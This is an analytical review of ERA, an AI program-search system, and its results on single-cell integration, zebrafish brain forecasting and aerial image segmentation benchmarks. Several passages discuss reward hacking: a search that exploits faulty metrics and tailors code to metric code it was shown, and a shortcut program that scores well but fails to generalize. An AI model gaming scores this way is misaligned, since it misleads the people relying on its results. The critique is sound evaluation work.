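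For ASW label, the groups are cell types. The metric averages s over all cells and rescales the result to (average + 1) / 2. If every T cell is on average 2 units from the other T cells and 8 units from the B cells, s is (8 − 2) / 8, or 0.75, for each T cell. If the B cells have the same distances, the score is 0.875. If the two types overlapped completely, the score would be 0.5.

For ASW batch, the groups are batches within one cell type, and overlap is now desirable. Each cell therefore scores 1 − |s|, and the metric averages these scores over the cells of each type, then over the types. Suppose T cells come from four equally large batches, and each cell is on average 2 units from the other cells in its own batch.

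| Arrangement of the four batches | Distance to the other three batches | ASW batch | Score if b is averaged over all other batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| All overlap | 2, 2, 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All lie apart | 8, 8, 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| They overlap in two separate pairs | 2, 8, 8 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The last arrangement still has a large batch effect, but it gets a perfect score because b includes only the nearest batch. Rautenstrauch and Ohler, in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, call this the "nearest-cluster issue". In their simulation, ASW batch was 0.98 both for data with no batch effect and data with a strong one.

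They first noticed the problem in real data with four batches from two sites, where the sites differed more than the donors within each site. ASW batch scored worse integrations higher than better ones. On the Human Breast Cell Atlas, it ranked the integrations in reverse order. It ranked them correctly on the Human Lung Cell Atlas, although the scores were close together.

ASW label has a different weakness. It favours compact, round groups, and real cell types may not have that shape. Three very different simulated arrangements all scored 0.65, including one with similar cell types and one with strong batch effects. Rautenstrauch and Ohler recommend that benchmarks stop using unadjusted silhouette metrics. Their corrected version of ASW batch averages over all the other batches, as in the last column of the table, and measures distance differently.

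Three of the 13 metrics (ASW label, ASW batch and isolated label ASW) are silhouette scores. Their faults probably explain little of ERA's lead over ComBat, which should come mainly from the graph metrics. Those include ARI and NMI, which Rautenstrauch and Ohler found to rank integrations reliably.

But Zappia, Richter and colleagues (2025), in *Feature selection methods affect the performance of scRNA-seq data integration and querying*, found that ARI, NMI, cLISI and ASW label are highly correlated. A program that improves the match between clusters and labels can therefore raise several metrics at once, so the average counts what is largely one improvement several times. They also found that graph connectivity behaves like a measure of biology, although Luecken and colleagues classed it as a measure of mixing.

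Benchmarks often rank the same methods differently depending on the metric, according to *A Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Batch Integration Metrics and sBEE* (Myradov, Houdjedj and colleagues, 2026).

### A model built to expose the metrics

Wang, Leskovec and Regev (2025), in *Limitations of cell embedding metrics assessed using drifting islands*, deliberately built a model, Islander, that would score well and be of little use to biologists. Islander is a small neural network trained directly on the cell-type labels. They compared it with 13 other embedding methods on 11 human cell atlases, which contain more than 3.5 million cells in total. Islander had the best overall score on every atlas, based on 12 of the standard metrics.

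Islander did this by moving each labelled cell type onto its own "island". In the fetal lung, several kinds of fibroblast (cells that build connective tissue) form a continuum, and Islander cut it into separate pieces. The islands' positions were also largely arbitrary. Over three training runs with similar scores, 14 different cell types appeared among the five nearest neighbours of one fibroblast type. A biologist who used these distances to work out which cells develop into which would get a different answer from each run.

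Wang and colleagues then scored the same embeddings with broader cell-type labels. Islander fell to 0.523, below plain PCA (0.557) and scVI (0.701). The ranking therefore depended on how finely the cells were labelled.

Islander is an extreme case, and ERA's best program is quite different. It doesn't use cell-type labels in any step, so it can't separate labelled types the way Islander does. But Islander shows that a method can have a high average score on these metrics, even across many datasets, and still seriously distort the data.

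### Referee 9's objections

In the *Peer Review File*, Referee 9 questions the task itself, in addition to the complaint about small gains. The referee suspects that the ERA team chose batch integration because a benchmark made it easy to score, and notes that it is a preprocessing step that doesn't itself produce biological insight. This is true, but I would give it little weight as an objection in a report of this kind.

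 Later analyses all start from the integrated data, so a real improvement at this step would still be useful.

The objection about labels is more serious. As Referee 9 points out, the labels come from other models and are not a clear ground truth, because researchers usually label cells by clustering them and naming the clusters. If they integrated the data before clustering, the labels may also favour the integration method they used. Wang and colleagues found such a case with scGraph, a new metric that checks whether an embedding preserves the similarities between cell types. BBKNN had the highest scGraph score on the fetal lung data, but the creators of that atlas had used BBKNN to integrate and label it. ERA's program would have a similar advantage on any benchmark dataset whose labels came from data integrated with BBKNN or ComBat.

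Referee 9 also argues that integrating data across patients probably removes real biology, because patients differ biologically as well as in how a laboratory handled their cells. This could happen in the benchmark's kidney data, which come from people with and without diabetic disease. Suppose a gene is 2 units more active in every cell from the diabetic donors. If each donor counts as a batch, ComBat treats this difference as part of the donors' batch shifts and removes most of it.

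The benchmark would probably not penalise a program for erasing a disease signal this way, and the program could even gain points. The cell-type labels would still fit, and the batches would mix better. HVG overlap would hardly change, because it compares the most variable genes within each batch, and adding the same amount to every cell in a batch doesn't affect how much a gene varies there.

Li, Lücken and colleagues (2026) support the referee on this point in *Toward informed batch correction for single-cell transcriptome integration*, a review with no new experiments. They argue that whether a difference is a batch effect depends on the question being studied. Differences between donors, for example, are a nuisance to someone cataloguing cell types but the subject of a study of how people vary, so a single score can't suit both.

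They also give an example of *overcorrection*, the removal of real biology along with the batch effect. The Human Lung Cell Atlas combined 14 datasets using leading methods. Afterwards, megakaryocytes (which produce platelets) and regulatory T cells (which restrain immune responses) were no longer distinguishable, although the original studies had identified them.

### How the ERA team responded

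The *Peer Review File* contains no reply to Referee 9. Michael Brenner, the corresponding author, wrote in a February 2026 letter that the domain reviewers had not yet reported, and the April letter contains replies only to other referees. The closest reply is to Referee 5, who asked about *reward hacking*, where a system gets a high score without doing the intended job.

The ERA team agrees that this is a real risk and describes two safeguards. People read the code to check that its score is justified, and the search has no access to the final test data.

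These are good safeguards against cheating and against programs that fit one dataset too closely. They don't address Referee 9's concern, because the search and the final test use the same kind of score. A program that gains from the nearest-cluster issue on the search data can gain in the same way on all six test datasets. Reading the code doesn't solve this either, since a correct program that doesn't cheat can still benefit from a faulty metric.

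ERA's search could make such a fault matter more, because it favours any change that raises the score, whatever the reason. The prompt also contains the code for the metrics, so the language model can tailor its code to them. However, the winning program consists mainly of two established methods, and neither was designed to exploit this benchmark.

In the final paper, Aygün and colleagues distinguish between optimising predictive models and genuine scientific discovery. The distinction is sensible, but a biologist can't use it to determine whether BBKNN (TS) preserves the differences between patients.

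### What happens when there is no batch effect?

A well-calibrated batch correction method should change almost nothing when the data has no batch effects. Antonsson and Melsted (2025), in *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses are often poorly calibrated*, tested this with eight common methods, including ComBat and BBKNN. They took datasets from human blood, human intestine, mouse brain and mouse heart, and randomly split the cells of each into two equal "batches" 25 times. They then ran each method and compared the results with the uncorrected data.

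They used ARI to measure how well the clusters before and after correction agreed. A score of 1 means identical clusters, and a score near 0 means no more agreement than chance.

| Method | Human blood | Mouse brain |
|---|---|---|
| ComBat | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Harmony | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Seurat | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The other five methods, including BBKNN, had considerably lower scores. BBKNN split the blood cells into extra clusters, some of which had disproportionately many cells from one of the fake batches. For comparison, Antonsson and Melsted also took two datasets and discarded half the sequencing reads in one batch, without applying any correction. In both datasets, BBKNN changed the clusters more than discarding the reads did.

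ComBat did well on clusters but badly on some comparisons of gene activity. Biologists often look for genes whose activity differs between two cell types, and may include the batch in the statistical model. In the intestine data, this analysis found around 200 such genes before correction and around 1,900 after ComBat, out of 2,000 tested. The altered gene table caused the excess, which largely disappeared when Antonsson and Melsted used the corrected data only to form clusters and ran the statistics on the original counts.

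This matters for ERA's program because the program also returns a gene table corrected by ComBat. A cautious user would take the embedding or the neighbour graph from BBKNN (TS) and use the original counts for any comparison of gene activity.

The study measures only the harm a method does, so a program that returned its input unchanged would get a perfect result. Antonsson and Melsted note that newer methods have outperformed ComBat at removing real batch effects. They recommend only Harmony, which ranked below ComBat in Open Problems, partly because of missing measurements. They did not test BBKNN (TS), and its behaviour is hard to predict from its parts because one largely preserved the clusters and the other did not.

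### Which tests would tell?

The easiest test is to run BBKNN (TS) on randomly split data, as Antonsson and Melsted did with the published methods. This would show whether the program introduces differences, but not whether it removes the right ones.

A laboratory could deal with the problem of labels by mixing cell lines in known proportions and measuring them in several batches, so that each cell's identity came from the experiment rather than from clustering. The cell lines would have to be fairly similar for this to be a hard test. Luecken and colleagues found that even generally poor methods did well on a pancreas dataset with very distinct cell types.

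Referee 9 suggests a cleaner case, measuring the same sample on two platforms, which would isolate the technical differences. *A benchmark of batch-effect correction methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Tran, Ang and colleagues, 2020) included a related scenario, with identical cell types measured using different technologies. A stronger test of ERA would use samples from healthy and diseased donors and split each one between the two platforms. A good program should bring the two halves of each sample together while keeping the disease difference that both platforms detect, so one that mixes everything would fail even with a high iLISI score.

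The most useful test for a biologist would check a finding that doesn't depend on the integration metrics. For example, researchers could run BBKNN (TS) on the 14 lung datasets and see whether they can still identify the regulatory T cells and megakaryocytes from the original studies.

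## How well did ERA predict the activity of a whole zebrafish brain?

ERA's general program predicted the fish's brain activity better than every method in the original benchmark, except at the very next time step. ERA developed a second program for that step alone, and it outperformed the benchmark methods there. In these comparisons, each method was given only about four seconds of past activity, and methods given a longer history can do better on distant forecasts. A later experiment on a simulated fish showed that this kind of search can produce a program that predicts very accurately even though its internal workings are wrong.

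### The recording

Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues introduced the Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark in *ZAPBench* (2025). They work mainly at Google Research, Harvard and the Janelia research campus, and Lueckmann also co-authored ERA.

Zebrafish larvae are transparent, and they are the only vertebrates in which researchers can currently record activity throughout the brain at the resolution of single cells. The recorded larva was six days old and carried a gene for a protein that glows when calcium enters an active neuron. A microscope moved a thin sheet of laser light through its brain and took a three-dimensional image every 0.914 seconds, producing 7,879 images in two hours.

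The experimenters paralysed the fish and projected patterns underneath it. They recorded the swimming signals that still reached its tail nerves. In some tests, they moved the pattern to match those signals, so the fish could "swim" in virtual reality. The session had nine conditions, including drifting stripes, flashes of light and dark, rotating patterns and complete darkness.

Software then located 71,721 probable neurons and averaged the brightness of each one in every image. The benchmark expresses activity as the fractional change from each neuron's recent baseline, so 0.2 means 20% brighter than that baseline.

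These values are an indirect and slow record of what neurons do. Zebrafish neurons can fire about a hundred times faster than the microscope takes images. Some cells on the underside of the brain are missing from the data, and flickering stripes from the microscope add noise that the researchers could not remove cleanly.

### The task and its score

A method receives a recording of past activity and must predict the next 32 steps, or about 29 seconds, for every neuron. The benchmark has a short version with 4 steps of history (under four seconds) and a long version with 256 steps (about four minutes). ERA used the short version.

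Eight of the nine conditions are split 70/10/20 into training, validation and test data. The ninth, TAXIS, is for testing only. In TAXIS, the left and right halves of the fish's view turn light or dark in different combinations.

The score is the *mean absolute error* (MAE). For a forecast h steps ahead,

MAE(h) = average of |predicted activity − recorded activity|

over all neurons and all starting times in the test data. If a neuron's activity is 0.10 and the forecast is 0.13, the error is 0.03. ERA's search minimised the average of this error over the 32 steps.

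Cautious forecasts tend to score better under absolute error. Suppose a neuron stays at 0 in 70% of similar situations and rises to 0.5 in the other 30%. Always predicting 0 gives an average error of 0.15, while predicting the true average, 0.15, gives an error of 0.21. The best forecast under this measure is therefore that the neuron never becomes active. Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge that absolute error captures little about the distribution of activity and suggest adding other measures.

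They also point out that nobody knows the lowest achievable error, because some brain activity is random and some depends on things the experiment did not record, such as smells. A small improvement could therefore be a large or small share of the improvement that is possible.

### The methods ERA had to beat

| Method | How it makes a forecast (short version) |
|---|---|
| Mean | Averages the neuron's last four values and repeats the result |
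| Stimulus | Uses the neuron's average past response to the same part of the stimulus |
| Linear | Takes a weighted sum of the last four values, with the same weights for all neurons |
| Time-Mix | Applies a small neural network to each neuron's history separately |
| TiDE | Does the same with a different network, and adds information about the coming stimulus |
| TSMixer | Works like Time-Mix, but also has layers that combine different neurons |
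| U-Net | Predicts the three-dimensional video and then reads off each neuron's brightness |

The simple methods are surprisingly hard to beat. On the short version, only 53 of 120 model runs had a lower error than the stimulus average at 32 steps ahead. Combining neurons in TSMixer brought no clear benefit, even though neurons influence one another. It is difficult to learn useful connections among 71,721 neurons from a two-hour recording.

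The U-Net was the strongest competitor. Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) built it in *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* to use the positions of neurons, which the separate traces leave out. The network shrinks each image to a coarse grid, where it can combine information from distant parts of the brain, and then expands the result back to full size. Its error in predicting one step ahead was about 8% lower than that of the best trace-based method.

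To find out where the advantage came from, Immer and colleagues replaced every neuron in the video with a uniform patch of its average brightness. The test error stayed at 0.0267, so detail inside the cells was not helping. When they randomly swapped the traces between cells, the error rose by only about 2%, to 0.0272, which shows that the network was making some use of relationships between nearby neurons.

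The forecasts also match the shape of the recorded activity poorly. Immer and colleagues correlated each 32-step forecast with the recording, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Given a short history, the video model averaged 0.15 and the best trace method 0.12. ERA's developers were trying to improve on methods that beat simple averages but mostly missed the rises and falls of individual neurons.

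### ERA's two forecasting programs

Aygün and colleagues gave ERA the activity traces, not the video. Its general program makes a forecast in four stages:

1. It passes small filters over each neuron's four past values to detect patterns such as a rise or a fall (*temporal convolutions*).
2. It computes a "global brain state", a short list of numbers that summarises the activity of the whole brain.
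3. It adds an *embedding* for each neuron, a list of numbers learned in training that lets the program treat neurons differently.
4. It sends all this through several *residual blocks*, layers that each make a correction to their input, and a final layer produces all 32 predictions at once.

The blocks use the same weights for every neuron, which keeps the program small. The brain summary gives each forecast some information about the other neurons without a separate connection for each of the roughly five billion ordered pairs of neurons.

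ERA assembled this design gradually. In the search that Aygün and colleagues publish as an example, the convolution appeared at program 43. Program 242 added the change from one time step to the next as an extra input, program 390 enlarged the embeddings and the brain summary, and program 775 won. The plot of that search covers validation errors from about 0.028 down to 0.026, so the whole visible improvement is around 7%. (Those errors come from different data than the video model's 0.0267, so the two can't be compared directly.)

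On the test data, the general program beat all the baselines at 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps ahead, but it did worse than the video model at one step ahead.

Aygün and colleagues then ran another search that scored only the one-step forecast. The winning program also summarises the whole brain, but uses *attention*, which means that it calculates how much weight each part of the input should get in the summary from the current activity. It then applies the summary through a layer similar to *FiLM* (feature-wise linear modulation):

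new feature = γ · old feature + β

where the program computes γ and β from the brain summary. The same feature of one neuron, such as a recent rise, can therefore count for more or less depending on what the rest of the brain is doing. The video model also uses FiLM, but to set how many steps ahead it should predict.

This program had the lowest one-step error of all the methods, but the comparison is somewhat uneven because a single video model predicts all 32 steps and was trained with equal weight on each. A video model trained only on the next step might also have done better.

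### How much does the win show?

No exact figure for ERA's lead is available, because Aygün and colleagues present the test errors as a bar chart, with a scale from 0.015 to 0.035, and the supplement has no table of the values. They ran each method three times and include 95% confidence intervals to take account of chance differences between training runs. Leads on this benchmark tend to be small. For example, Immer and colleagues reduced the video model's error by about 1.5% just by adding the validation data to its training data.

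The restriction to short history matters more. Lueckmann and colleagues found that methods with 256 steps of history (about four minutes) generally did better than those with 4 (about four seconds), especially when predicting far ahead, and that most models performed about equally well with the longer history. Many of the stimuli repeat about once a minute, so four minutes of history can include several earlier responses to the same pattern. ERA's win at 32 steps ahead was over other methods with four seconds of history, so it doesn't show that ERA's program would beat TSMixer or Time-Mix with four minutes.

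The benchmark was also only six months old when the ERA preprint appeared, and researchers from overlapping Google teams had built the baselines. Outside groups had not had years to improve on those baselines, as they had in single-cell integration. ERA's result is therefore good evidence that the search can quickly design a competitive forecasting model, but weaker evidence that it can outperform many competing specialists.

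The chart averages the error over conditions and doesn't show TAXIS separately. A separate result would be interesting because TAXIS is the only test condition with stimuli that don't appear in training. On TAXIS, the video model kept its advantage when predicting one step ahead, but not further ahead. TiDE did very badly because it relied on information about the stimuli, which were not in its training data.

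Aygün and colleagues add that their programs use information from other neurons effectively, something earlier trace methods did poorly. This is plausible, since both designs include a summary of the whole brain. Removing the summary and retraining would test this directly.

### The cost of training

Each of ERA's programs trains in less than two hours on one T4, an older and fairly cheap graphics processor (GPU). The video model took 36 hours on 16 A100s, which are much faster GPUs. That is 576 GPU hours, more than 288 times as many as an ERA program needs, before counting the difference in speed. This difference would matter to a laboratory that wanted to retrain a forecaster on its own fish.

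The advantage is much smaller against the other baselines. The trace methods train in about two hours on a single A100, so almost all of the saving from ERA's programs comes from the difference between the two chips.

These figures also leave out the compute used to find the programs. If each candidate took two hours, a search of 1,000 programs would need about 2,000 GPU hours, roughly three and a half times as many as one training run of the video model. But people also try many designs before settling on one. Immer and colleagues estimate that their experiments used roughly 100,000 GPU hours in total, although many of those experiments answered scientific questions and were not needed to build the final model. ERA's search probably used less compute than developing the video model did, but the ratio is far smaller than the training times suggest.

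### A forecast from simulated neurons

Neither winning program resembles a brain, and a neuroscientist would learn little about neurons from their weights. Aygün and colleagues therefore also asked ERA to build a forecaster with the neuron simulator Jaxley. Jaxley is *differentiable*, meaning a computer can calculate how a small change to any setting would alter the result. This makes it possible to tune thousands of settings with the methods used to train neural networks.

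The best program treats each neuron as a single electrical compartment and simulates it with a *Hodgkin–Huxley model*, a standard description of how charged particles flow through a cell's membrane. In general form,

C · dV/dt = I − Σ gₖ (V − Eₖ)

where V is the voltage across the membrane, C is its capacity to store charge, and I is the current entering the cell. Each type of channel k lets current through in proportion to its conductance gₖ, and pushes the voltage towards its own resting point Eₖ. The conductances change with the voltage, which allows the model neuron to fire.

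ERA's program adjusts the settings of each model neuron according to its recent activity and simulates each neuron independently. It then sends the results through an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses the activity of the whole population into a few numbers and expands them again. The autoencoder outputs a correction to every neuron's forecast, which substitutes for the unknown connections between neurons.

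This program was competitive with the trace baselines but did not match the video model. Aygün and colleagues don't explain why. One likely reason is that the equations describe voltage changes over milliseconds, while the data contain one slow calcium measurement per second, so many different settings could fit equally well. Another is that the program had no wiring diagram and simulated each neuron alone, so only the final correction could account for interactions between neurons. Because the program has so many flexible learned parts, its fair performance isn't evidence that the simulated membranes match the fish's.

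### A simulated fish with a known circuit

The mechanism behind a real fish's neural activity is unknown, so nobody can check whether an accurate program has found it. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, therefore used simZFish, a simulated larval zebrafish with a body, two cameras for eyes and a known brain circuit. The simulated fish watches moving stripes and turns or swims to follow them, as real larvae do.

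The researchers asked the same kind of tree search to predict 36 units in this circuit. Signals pass through them in order:

- Eight *early* neurons each receive one visual signal and change slowly. At every millisecond, an early neuron moves 1% of the way towards the value its input calls for, or 0.2% while the fish is swimming.
- Twenty-four *late* neurons combine the early ones. They have no memory, so their activity depends only on the early neurons at that moment.
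- Four *command* neurons combine the late ones, very slowly, and control swimming and turning.

The data contained 400,000 one-millisecond time steps under four patterns of motion. Three patterns supplied the training, validation and ordinary test data, and the fourth supplied a final test on an unfamiliar stimulus. A candidate program received the previous activity, the current visual signals and a flag for whether the fish was swimming. It then predicted 256 steps one at a time, using each prediction to make the next.

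Before searching, Lueckmann and colleagues tested the true circuit. Its error was practically zero when it received the visual signals, but without them it did worse than a baseline that repeated the last activity, because the circuit settled to rest while the real activity continued. A benchmark that omits what the animal senses can therefore rank the correct model below an obviously wrong one. ERA's task on the real fish was to forecast from past activity, which is a reason not to treat low error there as a sign of the right mechanism.

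### Two searches, with and without the wiring

Each search used Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model than the one in the main ERA experiments, to produce up to 500 programs. The prompt for the *unguided* search described only the data and the task, while the prompt for the *guided* search also included information about the circuit. Both searches scored programs by their error on validation data from the three familiar patterns.

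The best unguided program was nearly ten times as accurate as standard forecasting methods on familiar stimuli. It failed on the new one.

| Measure (lower is better) | Best program, unguided | Best program, guided | Median of top 50, unguided | Median of top 50, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on familiar stimuli | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| Error on the new stimulus | 0.13995 | 0.00027 | 0.00833 | 0.00030 |
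| Error in the connections | 8.33 | 0.26 | 7.58 | 0.34 |
| Error in the response, at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Error in the response, swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Activity runs from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.14 is large, and it is about 500 times the guided program's error. The median errors differ by a factor of about 28, which is a better guide to what guidance usually achieves. The unguided program with the best score had an error on the new stimulus 17 times the median of the top 50, so choosing by score on familiar data picked a program that generalized unusually poorly.

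The prompt for both searches included a warning that the test would contain unfamiliar patterns and that the model "must capture the underlying causal rules". This had no visible effect on the winning program from the unguided search. The validation data contained no unfamiliar patterns, so learning the rules gave a program no advantage in the search over learning a shortcut.

Lueckmann and colleagues measured the error in the connections by calculating how much a small change in each neuron would alter every other neuron one step later, and comparing the results with the true circuit. They measured the response error by switching on one neuron or all of them and comparing how the activity died away. The activity in the unguided program oscillated instead of decaying smoothly as it did in the true circuit.

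The unguided winner's code suggests how the shortcut works. It calculates each neuron's new value mostly from that neuron's old value plus a learned adjustment. This is right for the early and command neurons but wrong for the late ones, which have no memory. It still works on familiar stimuli because the early neurons change so slowly that the late ones hardly change from one millisecond to the next. For example, an early neuron at 0.5 moving towards 1 reaches only 0.505 after one step. The program can therefore predict late neurons from their own past and largely ignore the early neurons that drive them. A new pattern of motion changes how the groups relate, and the errors build up over 256 steps.

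### How much did the wiring diagram give away?

The guided program recovered which early neurons excite each late neuron, which inhibit it, and roughly how strongly. The prompt listed only which connections between them exist. This is a success because electron microscope images can show where neurons connect but don't directly give the strength of each connection.

But besides listing connections, the prompt sorted the neurons into the three groups, matched each early neuron to its visual signal, stated which groups depend on their own past activity, and described swimming as a switch. Stating that late neurons don't depend on their own past activity ruled out the unguided program's main mistake. Part of the 32-fold improvement in the connections therefore came directly from the instructions.

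The guided program also lacks the circuit's actual equations, using small neural networks where the simulation uses a weighted sum and a simple curve. People supplied the structure, and the search found how strongly, and in which direction, the parts affect each other. That describes the experiment more accurately than Aygün and colleagues' claim that the search autonomously discovered the true mechanisms.

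Each kind of search was run once, and the top 50 programs within a search are related, so the medians are not based on 50 independent results. The simulated data are also unusually favourable because they come from a fully observed circuit of 36 units, with no measurement noise. Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge that simZFish simplifies the brain and leave noisier, partly observed circuits for future work.

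A similar experiment on the real fish should become possible. After the recording, researchers imaged the same animal's brain with an electron microscope in enough detail to trace individual connections. In 2025 specialists were still correcting the automatic tracing, and a preliminary alignment had matched about 45,000 cells between the two sets of images. Lueckmann and colleagues recommend using the finished wiring diagram to limit which neurons can influence each other in a model, giving models the activity of the sensory neurons as an input, and judging them mainly on stimuli absent from training. The TAXIS condition already allows a modest version of that last test.

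## How good was ERA at labelling satellite and aerial images?

ERA's three best programs scored between 0.80 and 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the best published result in the comparison was 0.762. The lead is probably real but is weak evidence of a better method. All three programs combine well-known parts, and Aygün and colleagues took the competing scores from papers that may have trained and tested their methods differently. It is also unclear whether the search used the same images that were used for the final score.

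### The images and their labels

*Semantic segmentation* means giving every pixel in an image a label, such as "building" or "grass". A program has to work out what an image contains and where each thing begins and ends. Researchers use the resulting maps for tasks such as monitoring land use and responding to natural disasters.

The benchmark is the *dense labeling remote sensing dataset* (DLRSD), which builds on the older UC Merced Land Use Dataset. The UC Merced dataset has 2,100 photographs of places in the United States, 100 for each of 21 kinds of land use, such as harbours and golf courses. Each is about 256 by 256 pixels, and each pixel covers a square of ground about 30 centimetres wide. They are aerial photographs, although the ERA preprint calls them satellite images.

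UC Merced has one label per photograph, and DLRSD adds a label for every pixel, using 17 classes that include trees, pavement, cars and water. ERA's programs had 1,680 photographs to learn from, and the final score came from the other 420.

### Mean intersection over union

The score is the *mean intersection over union* (mIoU). For each class,

IoU = (pixels where prediction and truth both have the class) / (pixels where at least one of them has it)

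and mIoU is the average over all classes. Suppose an image has 16 pixels, of which 4 are building and 12 are grass. A program labels 4 pixels as building, but only 3 of them are right.

| Class | Both have it | At least one has it | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Grass | 11 | 13 | 0.85 |
| Mean | | | 0.72 |

The program labelled 14 of the 16 pixels correctly, or 88%, but its mIoU is only 0.72. A program that labelled every pixel as grass would get 75% of them right, but its mIoU would be 0.38 because it would score zero for buildings.

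Small objects are especially hard under this measure. If a program finds a square roof 100 pixels wide but draws it one pixel too small on every side, the IoU is 98² / 100², or 0.96. A car in these photographs is about 15 pixels by 6, and the same error gives (13 × 4) / (15 × 6), or 0.58. Maps that score 0.82 can therefore look nearly right to a person.

The mIoU weights all 17 classes equally, however rare they are. Raising one class's IoU by 0.17 raises the mIoU by 0.01, so a single class could account for the difference between two of ERA's programs. Aygün and colleagues don't report per-class scores or error bars for this task, so the order of the three programs means little.

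### Three programs made from known parts

| Program | Network | Encoder | Copies averaged per image | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution 1 | U-Net++ | EfficientNet-B7 | 8 | 0.81 |
| Solution 2 | SegFormer | MiT-B1 | 4 | 0.82 |
| Solution 3 | U-Net | SE-ResNeXt101 | 7 | 0.80 |

Like the zebrafish video model, all three networks have an *encoder* that shrinks each image and a *decoder* that expands the result back to full size. Shrinking blurs the edges of objects, so U-Net has shortcuts that carry fine detail directly from the encoder to the decoder. U-Net++ adds layers along these shortcuts. SegFormer's encoder is a transformer, which uses attention to relate distant parts of the image to each other. MiT-B1 is a small encoder, with about a fifth as many adjustable numbers as EfficientNet-B7, so the largest network did not get the highest score.

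The encoders in the two U-Net programs were *pretrained* on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled everyday photographs, so they could detect edges, textures and shapes before training on DLRSD began. This helps a lot with only 1,680 training images, because the network mainly has to learn how those features correspond to the 17 classes.

The programs also used *data augmentation*, which means training on altered copies of the images. A program might flip a photograph, rotate it or change its brightness, and it applies the same flip or rotation to the labels. Flips and rotations work well for pictures taken from above because these have no natural "up", so a rotated car park still looks like a car park. The two U-Net programs used many alterations from a library called Albumentations, while the SegFormer program used a simpler set.

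*Test-time augmentation* applies a similar idea after training. The program makes several flipped or rotated copies of a new image, labels each one, turns the results back to the original orientation and averages them. Suppose the network processes four copies and gives a pixel probabilities of 0.45, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.60 of being roof rather than pavement. Based on the first copy alone, the program would label the pixel pavement, but the average is 0.55, so it chooses roof. The drawback is that the network has to run four times instead of once.

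Engineers already used all of these techniques. ERA chose a combination of them, wrote working code for it and adjusted the details. Aygün and colleagues acknowledge that all three programs build on existing models, libraries and strategies.

### How the search reached 0.80

The published search for Solution 3 shows where the improvements came from. The third column of this table lists the highest score of any earlier program.

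| Program number | Main change | Previous best | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Training objective that combines Dice and cross-entropy | 0.485 | 0.632 |
| 49 | EfficientNet-B4 encoder | 0.735 | 0.756 |
| 77 | More varied augmentation, reweighted objective | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| 88 | SE-ResNeXt50 encoder | 0.771 | 0.778 |
| 102 | Longer training, new learning schedule | 0.779 | 0.793 |
| 130 | Test-time augmentation | 0.793 | 0.794 |
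| 549 | ResNeXt101 encoder | 0.807 | 0.811 |

The largest of these jumps came with a change to what the network minimises during training. *Cross-entropy* penalises errors pixel by pixel, so common classes dominate it. The *Dice* measure is twice the overlap divided by the combined size of the predicted and true regions. For the building in the earlier example, it is 2 × 3 / (4 + 4), or 0.75. It always rises and falls with IoU, so adding it brings training closer to the measure ERA was optimising.

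The gains in the table show that the search made most of its progress through ordinary engineering decisions. They don't isolate the effect of each change, because one rewrite can alter several things and may not start from the best program.

The search also took fairly little computing time. Each program took an average of 16.4 minutes on one T4 graphics processor (GPU), so about 1,000 programs took roughly 275 GPU hours.

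### Did the search use the test images?

Aygün and colleagues write that for each experiment they "validated model performance on the held out test set" of 420 images. If an "experiment" is a whole search, they scored only the finished program on those images. If it is a single program within a search, the test images guided the search, so the reported scores are somewhat inflated.

One discrepancy suggests that the search used different images from the final test. The best program in the search for Solution 3 scored 0.815, but the final results list Solution 3 at 0.80, and rounding can't explain the difference. (The supplement's plot labels program 717 as the winner, while its tree shows 717 at 0.810 and 771 at the top with 0.815. Someone may have swapped two digits, but 0.810 would not round to 0.80 either.) A small drop like this would be expected if the search had used some of the 1,680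 training images for validation and the winner was then tested on new ones.

Retraining the same program could also have lowered its score, because training a neural network involves chance. Or the final evaluation could have computed mIoU differently, for example by pooling the pixels of all images instead of averaging over images.

The supplement and the peer review do not settle the question. None of the referees who reviewed Aygün and colleagues' paper for *Nature* examined the image split. Referee 7 asked for a clearer distinction between validation and test scores, but was commenting on the COVID-19 task. Google Research has put the programs from the experiments online, and they could show whether each one set aside some of its training images. But a reader would also need the code that graded the programs to know which images produced the search scores.

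Even in the worse case, selection probably doesn't explain the whole lead over the published methods. The search passed 0.762 at program 77 and reached 0.793 at program 102, then gained only about 0.02 over the next 900 programs. Lucky results on particular images would matter most for these late gains. Inflation of about 0.02 would cast doubt on the difference between 0.80 and 0.82, but it would not bring the programs' scores down to 0.762.

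### How fair is the comparison?

| Published method | Year | Design | Reported mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Net | 2021 | Convolutional network that learns the context of regions | 0.762 |
| FURSformer | 2023 | Convolutional network combined with a transformer | 0.753 |
| SCGLU-Net | 2024 | Convolutional network with attention | 0.666 |
| MA-UNet | 2022 | U-Net with attention | 0.619 |
| W13 Net | 2025 | Lightweight convolutional network | 0.580 |

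These scores come from five separate papers, and Aygün and colleagues do not report rerunning any of the methods. In the single-cell benchmark, by contrast, every method had the same data and scoring formula. It is unclear from the comparison here whether the five papers used the same 420 test images, started from pretrained encoders or averaged over altered copies of each image, and any of these differences could change the score.

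The results should be treated with caution because the newest method has the lowest score and the oldest has the highest, which is odd if all five were compared under the same conditions. W13 Net may have been designed with a different aim, since a lightweight network gives up some accuracy to run on modest hardware. MA-UNet and ERA's Solution 3 are both versions of U-Net, but their scores differ by about 0.18. Differences in training could easily account for much of that gap.

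Test-time augmentation is the least worrying of the possible differences. According to the labels on the search plot, ERA added it at program 130, when the best score was already 0.793, so the search had overtaken RE-Net without it.

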